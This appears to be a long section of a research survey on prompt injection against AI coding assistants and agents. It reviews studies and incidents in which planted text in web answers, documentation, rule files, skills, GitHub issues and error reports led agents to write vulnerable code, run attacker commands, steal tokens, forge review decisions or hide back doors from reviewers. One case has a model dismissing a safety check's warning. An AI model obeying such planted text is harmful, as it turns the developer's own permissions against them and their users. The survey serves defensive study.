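Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, put the hostile text in web pages that an assistant consults, an attack they call HACKODE. A developer asks a question, the assistant retrieves an answer from a site such as Stack Overflow, and the model uses the answer to write its own code. The code in the retrieved answer is correct, so someone who checked it by hand or with a scanner would find nothing insecure. One of its comments, however, contains a short string of characters that means nothing to a human reader but leads the model to introduce a small error, such as copying one item too many into a block of memory.

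The researchers tested 35 programming problems that the models could not solve without help. The attack produced the intended weakness in 77% of cases on Llama 2 7B, 80% on Mistral 7B, 86% on StarChat2 15B and 94% on CodeLlama 7B, an average of 84%. They then connected Mistral and CodeLlama to a working assistant application, which read the hostile answers from local pages so that nothing dangerous went online. The reported success rate with the application was 76%.

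The percentages for the application correspond to 23 successes out of 28 for Mistral and 23 out of 33 for CodeLlama, where 28 and 33 are the numbers of attacks that had already worked in the first test. If the remaining attacks would have failed, the success rate over all 35 problems is about 66% for each model. Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the attacks still work after a change of wording, again counting only attacks that had worked before. They rephrased the question and the application's own instructions in five new ways. Of these attacks, 84% worked at least once more, but only 38% worked all five times.

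An attacker would also need to know which open-weight model the assistant used, or a closely related model, and get the assistant to retrieve the hostile page. Zeng and colleagues set up both conditions in their experiment and did not test any closed models.

Documentation is another kind of reference material, and hostile text in it can be readable. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) ran 2,800 trials on four models. A quarter of the trials used neutral context, and the rest used three kinds of planted context: an explicit insecure instruction in a comment, a subtler hint that security did not matter, and an example of vulnerable code.

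| Model | Trials | Neutral context | Planted context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 1,000 | 2.0% | 22.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1,000 | 12.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 500 | 0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 | 300 | 0% | 40.0% |

The headline result is a rise from 3.5% to 37.4%, or 10.7 times. Both figures are unweighted averages across the four models, so the 300 trials on GPT-4 count as much as the 1,000 on CodeLlama. Weighted by the number of trials, the rise is from 5.0% to about 31%, or roughly six times. Some of the detailed figures are also inconsistent. GPT-4's success rates for the three kinds of context are 80%, 10% and 10%. Each kind had the same number of trials, so the overall rate should be 33%, but it is reported as 40%.

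The differences between models are more informative than the average. CodeLlama hardly changed under attack. The two commercial models wrote no detectably vulnerable code in neutral conditions but the most under attack, and GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the explicit instruction every time. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may have made the commercial models more likely to follow hostile ones, but they did not test this, and Munir and colleagues' three pairs suggest the opposite.

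The two studies also differ on whether the text's position matters. Del Orbe and colleagues report a 62% success rate when the text came shortly before the code to be written and 23% when it was more than 300 tokens away. Munir and colleagues moved their comment to the top, middle and bottom of the file and found no clear difference, with rates of 80% to 87% on one model and 70% to 77% on another. They used only 30 handlers, so each rate has a margin of error of more than ten points either way. Their prompt also included an instruction to look for the comment, which would make its position matter less.

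The main reason for caution is that the models are old. The study appeared in June 2026 but used model versions available in December 2024, the smallest of which has 770 million parameters. No context was longer than 512 tokens, whereas a current coding agent may read many thousands of tokens before it writes anything.

### Insecure code without an attacker

Models also write vulnerable code without injected instructions. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 250 harmless requests. The scanner Semgrep detected a weakness in 23% of the outputs, even when the prompt asked for secure production code and named the weaknesses to avoid. In 12.7% of cases, the code was vulnerable but still passed its tests, the same combination that Heibel and Lowd had produced deliberately.

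The 23% figure comes from harmless requests that the researchers' software selected because they tend to produce vulnerable code, so it does not estimate the rate in everyday programming. All the code was Python, written in a single reply, and only Semgrep was used to check it. In a less selective sample of 203 tasks that real users had given to coding agents, the changes introduced at least one new Semgrep finding in 22 tasks (11%).

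Einstein and colleagues also noticed that harmless requests produced vulnerable code more often than requests that openly described a weakness. They suggest that safety training has made models more cautious with requests that sound malicious but has done little to reduce accidental flaws. If so, an attacker has good reason to make planted text sound like routine engineering.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, report much higher rates for agents built on newer models. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project and asked six agents to write it again from a specification that never mentioned security. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. They graded the results by running the finished programs and attacking them, so the scores don't depend on a scanner. The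 agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but it both worked and was secure in only 16% to 25%. The best result came from Claude Fable 5.

These tasks are deliberately harder than average. Each covers a place where human developers had made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured large projects and complicated repairs. Some agents also appeared to reproduce the original code from memory, including its vulnerability.

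Put side by side, the results without any planted text vary enormously.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Insecure results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munir and colleagues | Ordinary Python tasks | Ten open-weight models | 1.7–5.1% |
| Einstein and colleagues | Real requests to coding agents | Agents chosen by their users | 11% |
| Jenko and colleagues | Completions that can be secure or insecure | GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 22% |
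| Einstein and colleagues | Harmless requests selected for producing weaknesses | Frontier models, on average | 23% |
| Wu and colleagues | Code that once contained a real vulnerability | GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% working but vulnerable |

Newer models in the table do not consistently do better than older ones. The choice of task and the method of detection probably explain most of the spread. The same attack can therefore appear to have a large or small effect depending on a study's baseline. If Munir and colleagues had compared their handlers with tasks like those of Wu and colleagues, the planted comments might have seemed to add little.

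Injection mainly gives an attacker control over the weakness. An accidental weakness may be of any kind and anywhere in the program, and someone has to find it before they can exploit it. The stranger who planted the comment in the helper module knows what to look for in every shop that uses the package. Heibel and Lowd, Zeng and colleagues, and Jenko and colleagues counted only the requested weakness, which comes closer to measuring this advantage than counting any weakness. Models often write vulnerable code without being told to, so an unsafe query in the handler gives the shop's developer no evidence that anybody planted an instruction.

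### Current models and finished products

No experiment described here measures how often a planted comment makes a current frontier model write vulnerable code. Heibel and Lowd used the leading models of mid-2024, and Del Orbe and colleagues used versions from the end of that year. Munir and colleagues' study is recent but excludes closed and frontier models, which most developers use through commercial assistants and which have had the most safety training. Their single example with DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that the behaviour can occur in a newer model, but not how often it does.

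Models' susceptibility to injected instructions could change in either direction. Training models to rank instructions by their source should help when the software marks the sources correctly, but better models are also better at following instructions, including bad ones. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to each task, and GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. This shows that a few words in a frontier agent's context can strongly affect how often it produces working and secure code. However, the sentence was part of the user's request and asked for more security, so the result doesn't show that a stranger's comment could reduce security by as much.

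A finished product adds further uncertainty because it has its own system prompt, selects which files the model sees, and may filter suggestions or show them to a developer who rejects them. An agent that can run commands might also expose the weakness through its own tests, or might do something worse than write weak code. For the attack on the shop to succeed, the comment has to enter the context, the model has to follow it, and the developer has to keep the result. The experiments always place the comment in the context, so they estimate only how likely the model is to follow it.

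Del Orbe and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the documentation available to a tool were hostile, the overall rate of vulnerable code would be 0.05 × 37.4% + 0.95 × 3.5%, or 5.2%, about 1.5 times the 3.5% baseline. The arithmetic is right, but the 5% is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. At 0.1%, the same formula gives 3.53%, and the attack would be hard to detect among the model's ordinary mistakes, even though it would be just as dangerous to the shops it reached.

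## Experiments on coding agents that can run commands

If planted text gets a coding agent to run a command, the damage happens on the developer's machine while the agent is still working, so the attacker may not have to wait for the developer to keep weak code.

### What changes when the model acts

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to fix a failing test of the order handler. The agent opens the test, the handler and the helper module, reads the issue in which a customer reported the fault, runs the test, reads the error and perhaps installs a newer version of a package. Its context grows at every step, whereas a completion tool receives one batch of context and returns one suggestion. Strangers may have written much of the text added to the agent's context.

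An agent also keeps going after an error or a poor result. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* describes a test in which planted text asked an assistant to find stored cloud credentials. The assistant first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory. The attacker did not need to know where the credentials were, because the agent worked that out.

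The agent's commands normally run with the developer's permissions, as do the scripts it writes. Most agents can ask for approval before each command, but developers often turn this off to work faster.

Researchers judge an attack more by the commands the agent ran or the files it changed than by what it wrote, and the agent's text may not match its actions. In one test, the code editor Cursor described a change to a login setting as sensitive and asked the user to review the commands first. Such a warning protects the user only if the software waits for an answer before running the commands.

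### AIShellJack

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, built a test framework, AIShellJack, and used it to test two editors with built-in agents, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a real open-source project. They then inserted a plainly worded request for one of 314 actions into each rule file. The actions came from a public library for testing whether security software detects intruders, and they covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

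The researchers then asked the editor to reorganise the project's code according to the rule file, gave it three minutes and logged every command. Both editors had permission to run any command without asking.

The main reported success rates range from 41% to 84%. The experiments covered two editors and five codebases, but only Cursor's Auto mode, in which the editor chooses the model, was tested on all five codebases. The other four settings were tested only on the TypeScript project. There were nine runs of 314 tests each, or 2,826 tests in total.

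| Editor and model | Codebases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | All five | 66.9–84.1% |
| Cursor, Auto mode | TypeScript project | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript project | 76.8% (73.9% in a later breakdown) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript project | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | TypeScript project | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TypeScript project | 41.1% |

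Gemini was the more vulnerable of the two named models in Cursor but the less vulnerable in Copilot, so neither model's attack success rate in one editor would carry over to another.

Software scored the tests by comparing the commands the agent ran with the command the researchers expected. It recorded a success if at least a fifth of the expected command matched, or if any part matched that was not routine preparation, such as creating a folder. This loose rule might have counted agents that were only looking around the project, so two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand. They found that the software had scored 99.1% of them correctly, and that 89.6% of the successes had carried out the whole action, while the rest had only begun it. If that proportion holds across all the tests, counting only completed actions would lower the range of success rates to roughly 37–75%.

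The score also gives every action the same weight. In Cursor's Auto mode, actions that gather information about the machine succeeded 91% of the time, but one of these only lists the environment variables, which developers often do themselves. Actions that send data out of the machine succeeded 56% of the time, the lowest rate of the eleven categories, and actions that gain a lasting foothold succeeded 63% of the time. In their survey, Maloyan and Namiot wrongly give these last two rates as 84% and 41%, figures that describe different editor settings.

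The attack's success depended heavily on how the attacker framed the planted text. On a subset of 20 actions in Cursor, the original wording produced 15 successes, and four other versions of the developer's request produced 18 or 19. Reframing the planted text without changing the actions reduced the successes to one in one version and none in another. If Liu, Zhao and colleagues had used either of those versions for the whole experiment, they might have reported that Cursor was almost immune.

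They also tried planting instructions to put the commands in the project's source code. The resulting code contained the harmful commands in 277 of 314 tests (88%). An approval prompt for terminal commands offers little protection here, because the developer would run the commands by starting the program.

### Newer releases and newer models

AIShellJack describes software from mid-2025. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) later revised their study, *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, to cover releases and models from 2026, so it gives a better idea of what has changed since. In their experiment, the developer has connected the agent to a tool that an attacker controls and asks the agent for a simple maze game. The attack succeeds if the agent calls its command tool to download and run the attacker's program. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts for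 four of the six agents.

| Agent | Older release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Sonnet 4.6 | Newer release, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7 | 0 | 0 | Not available |
| Cursor | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Windsurf | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cline | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first two columns of results keep the model the same and change the agent. Claude Code and Cursor improved a great deal, while Windsurf and Cline did not. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to a redesign of Claude Code and Cursor, whose newer versions initially show the model only the names of outside tools. Hostile text in a tool's description therefore no longer enters the context automatically.

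They call this separation the decisive layer of defence and the model's own training insufficient. Their results only partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also resisted every attempt in Windsurf and Cline, which did not have the redesign, so for those two models training seems to have been enough to stop this particular attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a recent model, complied every time in the same two agents. Someone who changes the model in the agent's settings may therefore lose the protection without noticing.

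Ten attempts are very few. A run of ten failures is still compatible with a true success rate of about one in four.

An older version of Claude Code shows why a safety check needs the power to block a command. A second, smaller model correctly flagged a command as unsafe, but the main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the strongest models have become harder to attack with plain injected instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that these models resisted real attacks collected from GitHub by refusing the task or pointing out the injection, though a smaller model carried out some of the attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as more robust than any earlier Anthropic model on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

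### When the harm is in a skill's own code

Many skills that developers install include scripts for the agent to run as well as written instructions. In *PhantomSkill*, Lin and Yu (2026) altered useful skills in different ways and asked agents to use them for their advertised purpose. Harmful instructions in a skill's text never succeeded against GPT-5.5 in Cursor. The agent warned the user, refused or asked for confirmation in 42% of those trials. In the rest, it apparently ignored the instructions silently, so the user would not have learned that the skill was hostile.

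When the harmful behaviour was in the skill's own code, it succeeded in 46% to 59% of trials, depending on how well the code disguised it. With the best-disguised code, the success rate in Cursor was 96% for GLM-4.7, 59% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Qwen3 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 gave a warning in 90% of trials. Qwen3 never did, so caution does not explain the attack's fairly low success rate against it. Qwen3 may have failed to run the scripts properly, although Lin and Yu do not examine this.

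The attack on the skill's text is clearly prompt injection, since it depends on the model following instructions that the user did not intend. The attack through the code fits the definition less well. The user wants the agent to use the skill, and the script that causes the harm does not need to give the model any instructions. A developer who ran the same script by hand would suffer the same harm. This is closer to an ordinary malicious package, and Lin and Yu say that executable files, not textual instructions, are the main carrier of the harm.

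The agent still plays a part, because it may read the script, it decides whether to run it, and it provides access to the developer's files and credentials. But its mistake here is failing to recognise that a stranger's code is dangerous, rather than obeying a stranger's instructions. If the shop's developer installed a hostile skill for updating the database, a model that ranked every instruction perfectly by its source could still run the skill's script. The 0% result is good news about resistance to injected instructions, but it has little bearing on whether an agent recognises dangerous code.

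### False dependencies

An agent can also cause harm by choosing the wrong package. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that poisoned rule files can lead agents to replace a well-known package's name with a made-up one that the attacker has chosen and can register. The attack worked to some extent on every agent tested, but much less often when agents changed large existing projects than when they wrote short new programs.

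A false dependency is harmful even if the program that contains it works perfectly. Once the name is in the shop's package list, every colleague and every server that builds the project will try to download whatever someone has published under that name, and may run it during installation. If nobody has published anything, the build fails, and the first person to register the name can supply code to all of them. The owner of the name can also publish a harmless package now and replace it later. A reviewer would see only one more import, possibly with a name very similar to a familiar one.

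An agent's response to errors can help the developer. In 33 of 87 tasks involving one package, Claude Code wrote the false name, got an import error and went back to the real package. If the false package had already been installed, no error would have prompted this correction.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These results don't show whether one product is safer than another or how much agents have improved since 2025, because the studies measured success differently. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models in coding and other agent tasks, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and also concealed it. The 84% from AIShellJack had no such condition and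 included actions that the agent had only begun. The competition's total also includes the failed attempts of people who were still working out what to try. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks and beat every model, so even the 0.5% rate does not mean that a model would withstand a persistent attacker.

The choice of attack can affect the results as much as the scoring does. Xie and colleagues adapted attack text from AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, and it never worked on the older releases of the six agents. Their own attack worked on all six, often in every attempt.

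The attacker's goal matters too. Fu and colleagues planted text in a service's diagnostic messages and found that Codex and Claude Code collected the machine's IP address every time but never changed file permissions. The agents may have been resisting the second action or merely the suspicious words in the request, and the test could not distinguish between the two. Results for GPT-5.5 show a similar contrast between studies. The model followed none of Lin and Yu's plain instructions, but it usually accepted the false packages in tests by Wang and colleagues, who had used software to refine their planted text.

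Permissions and approval settings rarely match either. AIShellJack and the package study both turned off confirmation, so they measured what an agent does without human approval. With confirmation on, the result would also depend on whether a person reads the request and rejects it, which neither study measured.

Testing several current agents against the same attacks gives a fairer comparison. *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) does this with poisoned repositories and reports these success rates for ordinary requests.

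| Task | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the project's environment | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

The attack succeeded ten times as often against Codex with GPT-5.4 when the user asked it to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug, although the hostile text was in a test file both times. A study that used only the bug-fixing task would have made Codex look fairly safe. When the task was to run the tests, the attack succeeded less than a quarter as often against OpenCode with the same model as against Codex.

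Other studies confirm that the software around the model has a large effect on attack success. *NameTrap* (2026) compares six agents running the same model and reports success rates from 22.5% to 56.0%, though success in that study meant vulnerable code, not a harmful command. When Fu and colleagues moved their attacks from a bare research agent to commercial products, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and from 98.0% to 58.7% for Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Testing only the bare agent would have overstated the danger to users of either product, though the danger was still serious.

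A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent is completing few tasks. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), standard indirect injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. But Codex completed 70.0% of the legitimate tasks under attack, while Claude Code completed only 36.7%. An agent that gives up early has fewer opportunities to do harm, but a developer who finds it useless may switch to a less cautious one.

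Claude Code had a lower rate than Codex in all three studies that tested both on commands or actions, which is some evidence that the difference is real. The gap between Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code was 39 points in *Beyond the Payload* when the task was to run the tests, but the gap in the study by Fu and colleagues was under three points, which could easily be chance. Each study also paired Codex with an OpenAI model and Claude Code with an Anthropic one, so the results don't show whether the agent or the model accounts for the difference.

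## What has been found in public repositories and deployed tools

In the experiments on coding agents, researchers supplied the hostile text themselves. Other researchers had already counted planted instructions on web pages and in résumés. In November 2026, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware published what they believe is the first count for a site where programmers share code, in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*

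Researchers searched GitHub for text that a person reading the page can't see but an agent receives in full. This text is usually in an HTML comment, which the page does not display. Such comments are common and mostly innocent. For example, a project might use one to leave guidance in its bug report form. But because an agent normally gets the raw text, it can read parts of a bug report that the maintainer doesn't see.

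### How the count worked

About 95.1 million of the items came from a crawl of every public issue (a bug report or request) and pull request (a proposed change to the code) created between 1 June and 30 September 2026. The other 47.6 million, approximately, came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which added comments and reviews and extended the study back to August 2025. The archive is far from complete; in August 2026 it held about 2% as many issues as the crawl.

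Nakibly and Babo also searched a month of data for phrases typical of injections. They found 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from people reporting, quoting or testing prompt injection, and others were ordinary English. For the main study, they therefore searched for hidden text, whatever its wording, and narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | Items remaining |
|---|---|
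| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, apart from routine markers left by bots | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a fast language model flagged as possible instructions to an AI | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items with text that did not come from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Items that reviewers confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

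GitHub copies a project's template, including hidden comments, into each new issue or pull request, so the template text appears to come from whoever filed the item. The template check alone removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept.

Reviewers then examined all 5,251 remaining items, along with the surrounding repository and sometimes its code. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of them as attacks, but only 32 were. Another 11 real attacks had a milder label. Relying on the model's labels alone would have produced a count almost 24 times the real number of attacks and still missed a quarter of the real ones. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, and the two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper does not report how often they initially agreed.

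### Projects instructing their own agents

Attacks made up 2% of the 2,281 findings.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| To instruct or coordinate the project's own agents | 1,519 | 178 |
| To steer what somebody's AI writes | 374 | 156 |
| To restrict, identify or trap agents | 345 | 96 |
| To attack another party's agent | 43 | 32 |

In 71% of these cases, agents were using hidden comments to leave messages for other agents. Hidden comments suit this purpose well because the agent has to read the issue anyway, people don't have to look at the clutter, and the project needs no separate messaging system. One project runs several worker agents that could pick up the same issue. A worker posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the worker with the earliest claim takes the issue. In most of the other cases, the comment contained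 instructions for the project's AI from a maintainer or a template.

Automated workers post a great deal, which inflates the count. Five projects produced 56% of the findings in this category. Counted by repository, coordination is only slightly more common than steering, which is often a routine request such as asking for a code review in Japanese. But coordination grew in the crawl from 1.9 findings per million new items in June to 10.1 in September, and from 11 projects to 69.

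These messages are harmless in intent, but anyone who can comment on a public thread can type one. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. A forged marker would work only if the software reading it failed to check who had posted it, and the researchers did not test whether that happens. They found no attack that imitated a marker a project used.

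Most of the restrictive texts set rules for agents. The OpenHands projects, for example, tell agents to leave one section of the pull request form for a human to complete. Only 4% of the restrictive texts in the crawl were traps, such as a request that automated contributors add robot emojis to their titles.

### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. They excluded owners' tests of their own systems and harmless probes openly identified as tests. That left 43 attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items.

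Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal secrets, such as the access token that lets an agent change a repository. One was attached to a plausible bug report for Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. It was a request, addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent by role, to copy the token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Another eight were meant to forge an agent's decision, for instance with a fake internal note stating that an issue had already passed review.

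The remaining 16 tried to make the agent do an extra task. Eleven of these came from one account, which posted the same bait in eleven of its own repositories on a single day. Before fixing the advertised bug, an agent was supposed to star the account's repositories and follow the account. Without this campaign, there are 32 attacks, or one in about 4.5 million items, and theft accounts for 59% of them instead of 44%.

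One of the side jobs resembles the attack on the shop. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent implement features that users requested through the bot. A user requested a new command and hid instructions in the request for the agent to award that user a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to conceal this from reviewers. The attacker only needed the owner to keep the generated code, and didn't have to steal a password or run a command on the owner's machine.

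The attackers chose their targets with some care. Twenty-four of the attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 17 of those agents did triage (sorting and labelling new issues). Nineteen attacks were on projects from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had read the project's configuration.

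The average of one in 3.3 million is far too low for a prominent project such as Gemini CLI, which received four of the 43 attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the last of the four attacks had a number just under 29,000. Even over the project's whole history up to that point, the rate was at least one attack in about 7,200 items, more than 400 times the average.

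Some of the 43 may be the work of security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted its attack. Nakibly and Babo count these cases as attacks because such a service can receive a real secret, and the victim can't tell the difference.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact. Eight had been deleted, seven of them bait issues that the attacker's own account had removed. Only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Any agent that opens a closed issue can still read it, though many maintainers may think that closing an issue deals with it.

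The researchers also checked the README files of the two million most-starred repositories and found four attacks, which were two texts that each appeared in two copies of a project. They found none in 250,000 READMEs from new repositories. Maintainers write their own READMEs, and few want to attack the people who use their software, but anyone with an account can open an issue.

### Replaying the attacks

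Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline to find out whether they could have worked. They gave each item to five models as a project's agent would receive it, with a short system prompt for its role and tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were dummies that only recorded each request. Each model answered once with the hidden comments and once without them.

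| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models tested, carried out 19% of the attacks, seven in full and one in part. It followed four of the eight that forged a decision and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures happened when it was acting as a triage agent. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to pick a small, cheap model, so the weakest model in the test may be the most likely to face these attacks.

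When none of 43 attacks on a model succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted half of the attacks by giving no answer, which also left the legitimate task undone. It gave no answer to six items even after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text.

The replay also recorded only one response per attack. An agent asked to add a feature to the game bot would probably read the code first and write the back door several steps later, if at all, so the test would count it as having resisted. None of the five models carried out any of the 16 side jobs, but for multi-step attacks like this one, that result covers only the first step.

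No attack succeeded once the researchers had removed the hidden comments. This was close to inevitable, because they had collected only attacks with hidden instructions, and removing the comments kept those instructions from the model. Still, a simple filter would have stopped every attack they found, and GitHub already applies one to its Copilot cloud agent. Such a filter also deletes the hidden messages that projects leave for their own agents, and an attacker can get around it by putting instructions in visible text.

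### Attacks outside the census

The census excludes visible instructions, even those in issue titles. It also excludes source code, commit messages and rule files (the entry point AIShellJack used). The census would not have counted the comment in the shop's helper module for both reasons, since the comment is in a source file and visible to anyone who opens it.

Private repositories are missing too, although companies also run agents there. The crawl also missed any issue that its author had already deleted, which an attacker might do as soon as the agent had responded. Comments and reviews appear only in the archive's small sample. Nobody checked the millions of hidden texts that the fast model did not flag, so the number of attacks it missed is unknown. The count of 43 is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be much larger.

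Microsoft (2026) describes an attack that got further. It targeted an AI bot in a fork, or copy, of a large open-source documentation project. The bot could search the files, read them and propose changes, and anyone could trigger it by opening an issue. An issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature led the bot to add an invisible element to one of the pages. If a maintainer or an automated process had merged the change, the published page would have stolen its visitors' login sessions.

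The bot did what the attacker wanted, but Microsoft reports no merge and believes the attacker was using the fork to find out which texts work. This was therefore an attempted attack in which the injection succeeded but caused no known harm. The case also shows why a count of planted texts can't be used as a count of compromised agents, since the census did not record how any project's agent responded.

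### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Reports of flaws in finished products have a different bias. Security companies look for working attacks and publish the ones they find, often while selling protection against them. Such a report can show that an attack is possible, but not that it is common.

After seeing attempts like the one on the fork, Microsoft examined Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside a project's automated workflows. Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell commands from the workflow's secrets, but not its file-reading tool. In a laboratory workflow that outsiders could trigger, planted text caused the agent to read an API key and disclose it in a form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May. Microsoft does not describe any theft through the flaw.

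Microsoft first had a frontier model probe the running agent from outside for an hour, and the model found nothing, even though the product was vulnerable. The flaw was found only when the researchers gave the model the program's code and directed its work.

#### Error-tracking data

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use it contain a public key that visitors' browsers use to submit errors, so an outsider can submit a false one. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Tenet Security exploited this by submitting reports with instructions formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the command in it. Agents did so even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted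 data.

Fu and colleagues found this channel very effective in their experiments, but here a legitimate service delivers false data. If the shop's developer used Sentry, a stranger could reach the developer's agent without publishing a package or opening an issue.

Tenet reported an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said it had confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. Muncaster does not explain what the 85% is a share of. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a usable key. These organisations could receive a false report, but the count does not show how many have an agent that reads Sentry's reports and may run commands.

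According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code, a package that Tenet controlled. If so, an outsider's code ran on the systems of real companies, not just in a laboratory. The test was not a criminal attack, and Muncaster's account describes no theft.

Forkast's report of Sentry's response relies on Tenet's account. According to that account, Sentry acknowledged the report on the day it arrived, 3 June, but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did turn on a filter for one particular string, but an attacker can avoid such a filter by rewording the attack. Sentry's refusal has some merit, because browsers need a public key to report errors, and Tenet itself attributes the weakness to how agents treat tool output. Forkast adds that other services, including the issue tracker Jira, return outside data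 to agents in the same way.

#### Azure DevOps

A similar problem in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting code and tracking work, became public in July 2026. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden instructions there can lead a coding agent to open sensitive data with the developer's permissions. The person who writes the instructions doesn't need access to the data, because the agent already has it. An attacker could use this weakness, but the finding isn't evidence that one has.

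#### An apparently clean repository

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository that researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, built to look like an ordinary software project. When the researchers asked Claude Code to get it running, the agent installed the project and met an error message that named a setup command. It ran the command, which started a script that fetched a setting from a server record under the attacker's control and executed it. This gave the attacker control of the machine with all the developer's permissions, while the developer saw only two routine lines of output.

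Hall and Engelbrecht report one successful run and give no success rate. They treat the setup step as authorised in advance, so the demonstration does not show what would happen if a cautious user had to approve each command. Neither their post nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* names a victim or quotes a reply from Anthropic.

They also overstate their case when they say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The harmful command was stored elsewhere, and the attacker could change it at any time without touching the repository. But the repository did contain the script that fetched an outside value and executed it. A reviewer who read the script, or a scanner with a suitable rule, could have flagged that line without knowing what the value would be.

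Much of the danger comes from the code, as with the hostile skills that Lin and Yu tested. The agent added to it mainly by treating an error message as a reason to run a stranger's script, before a person had a chance to look at it.

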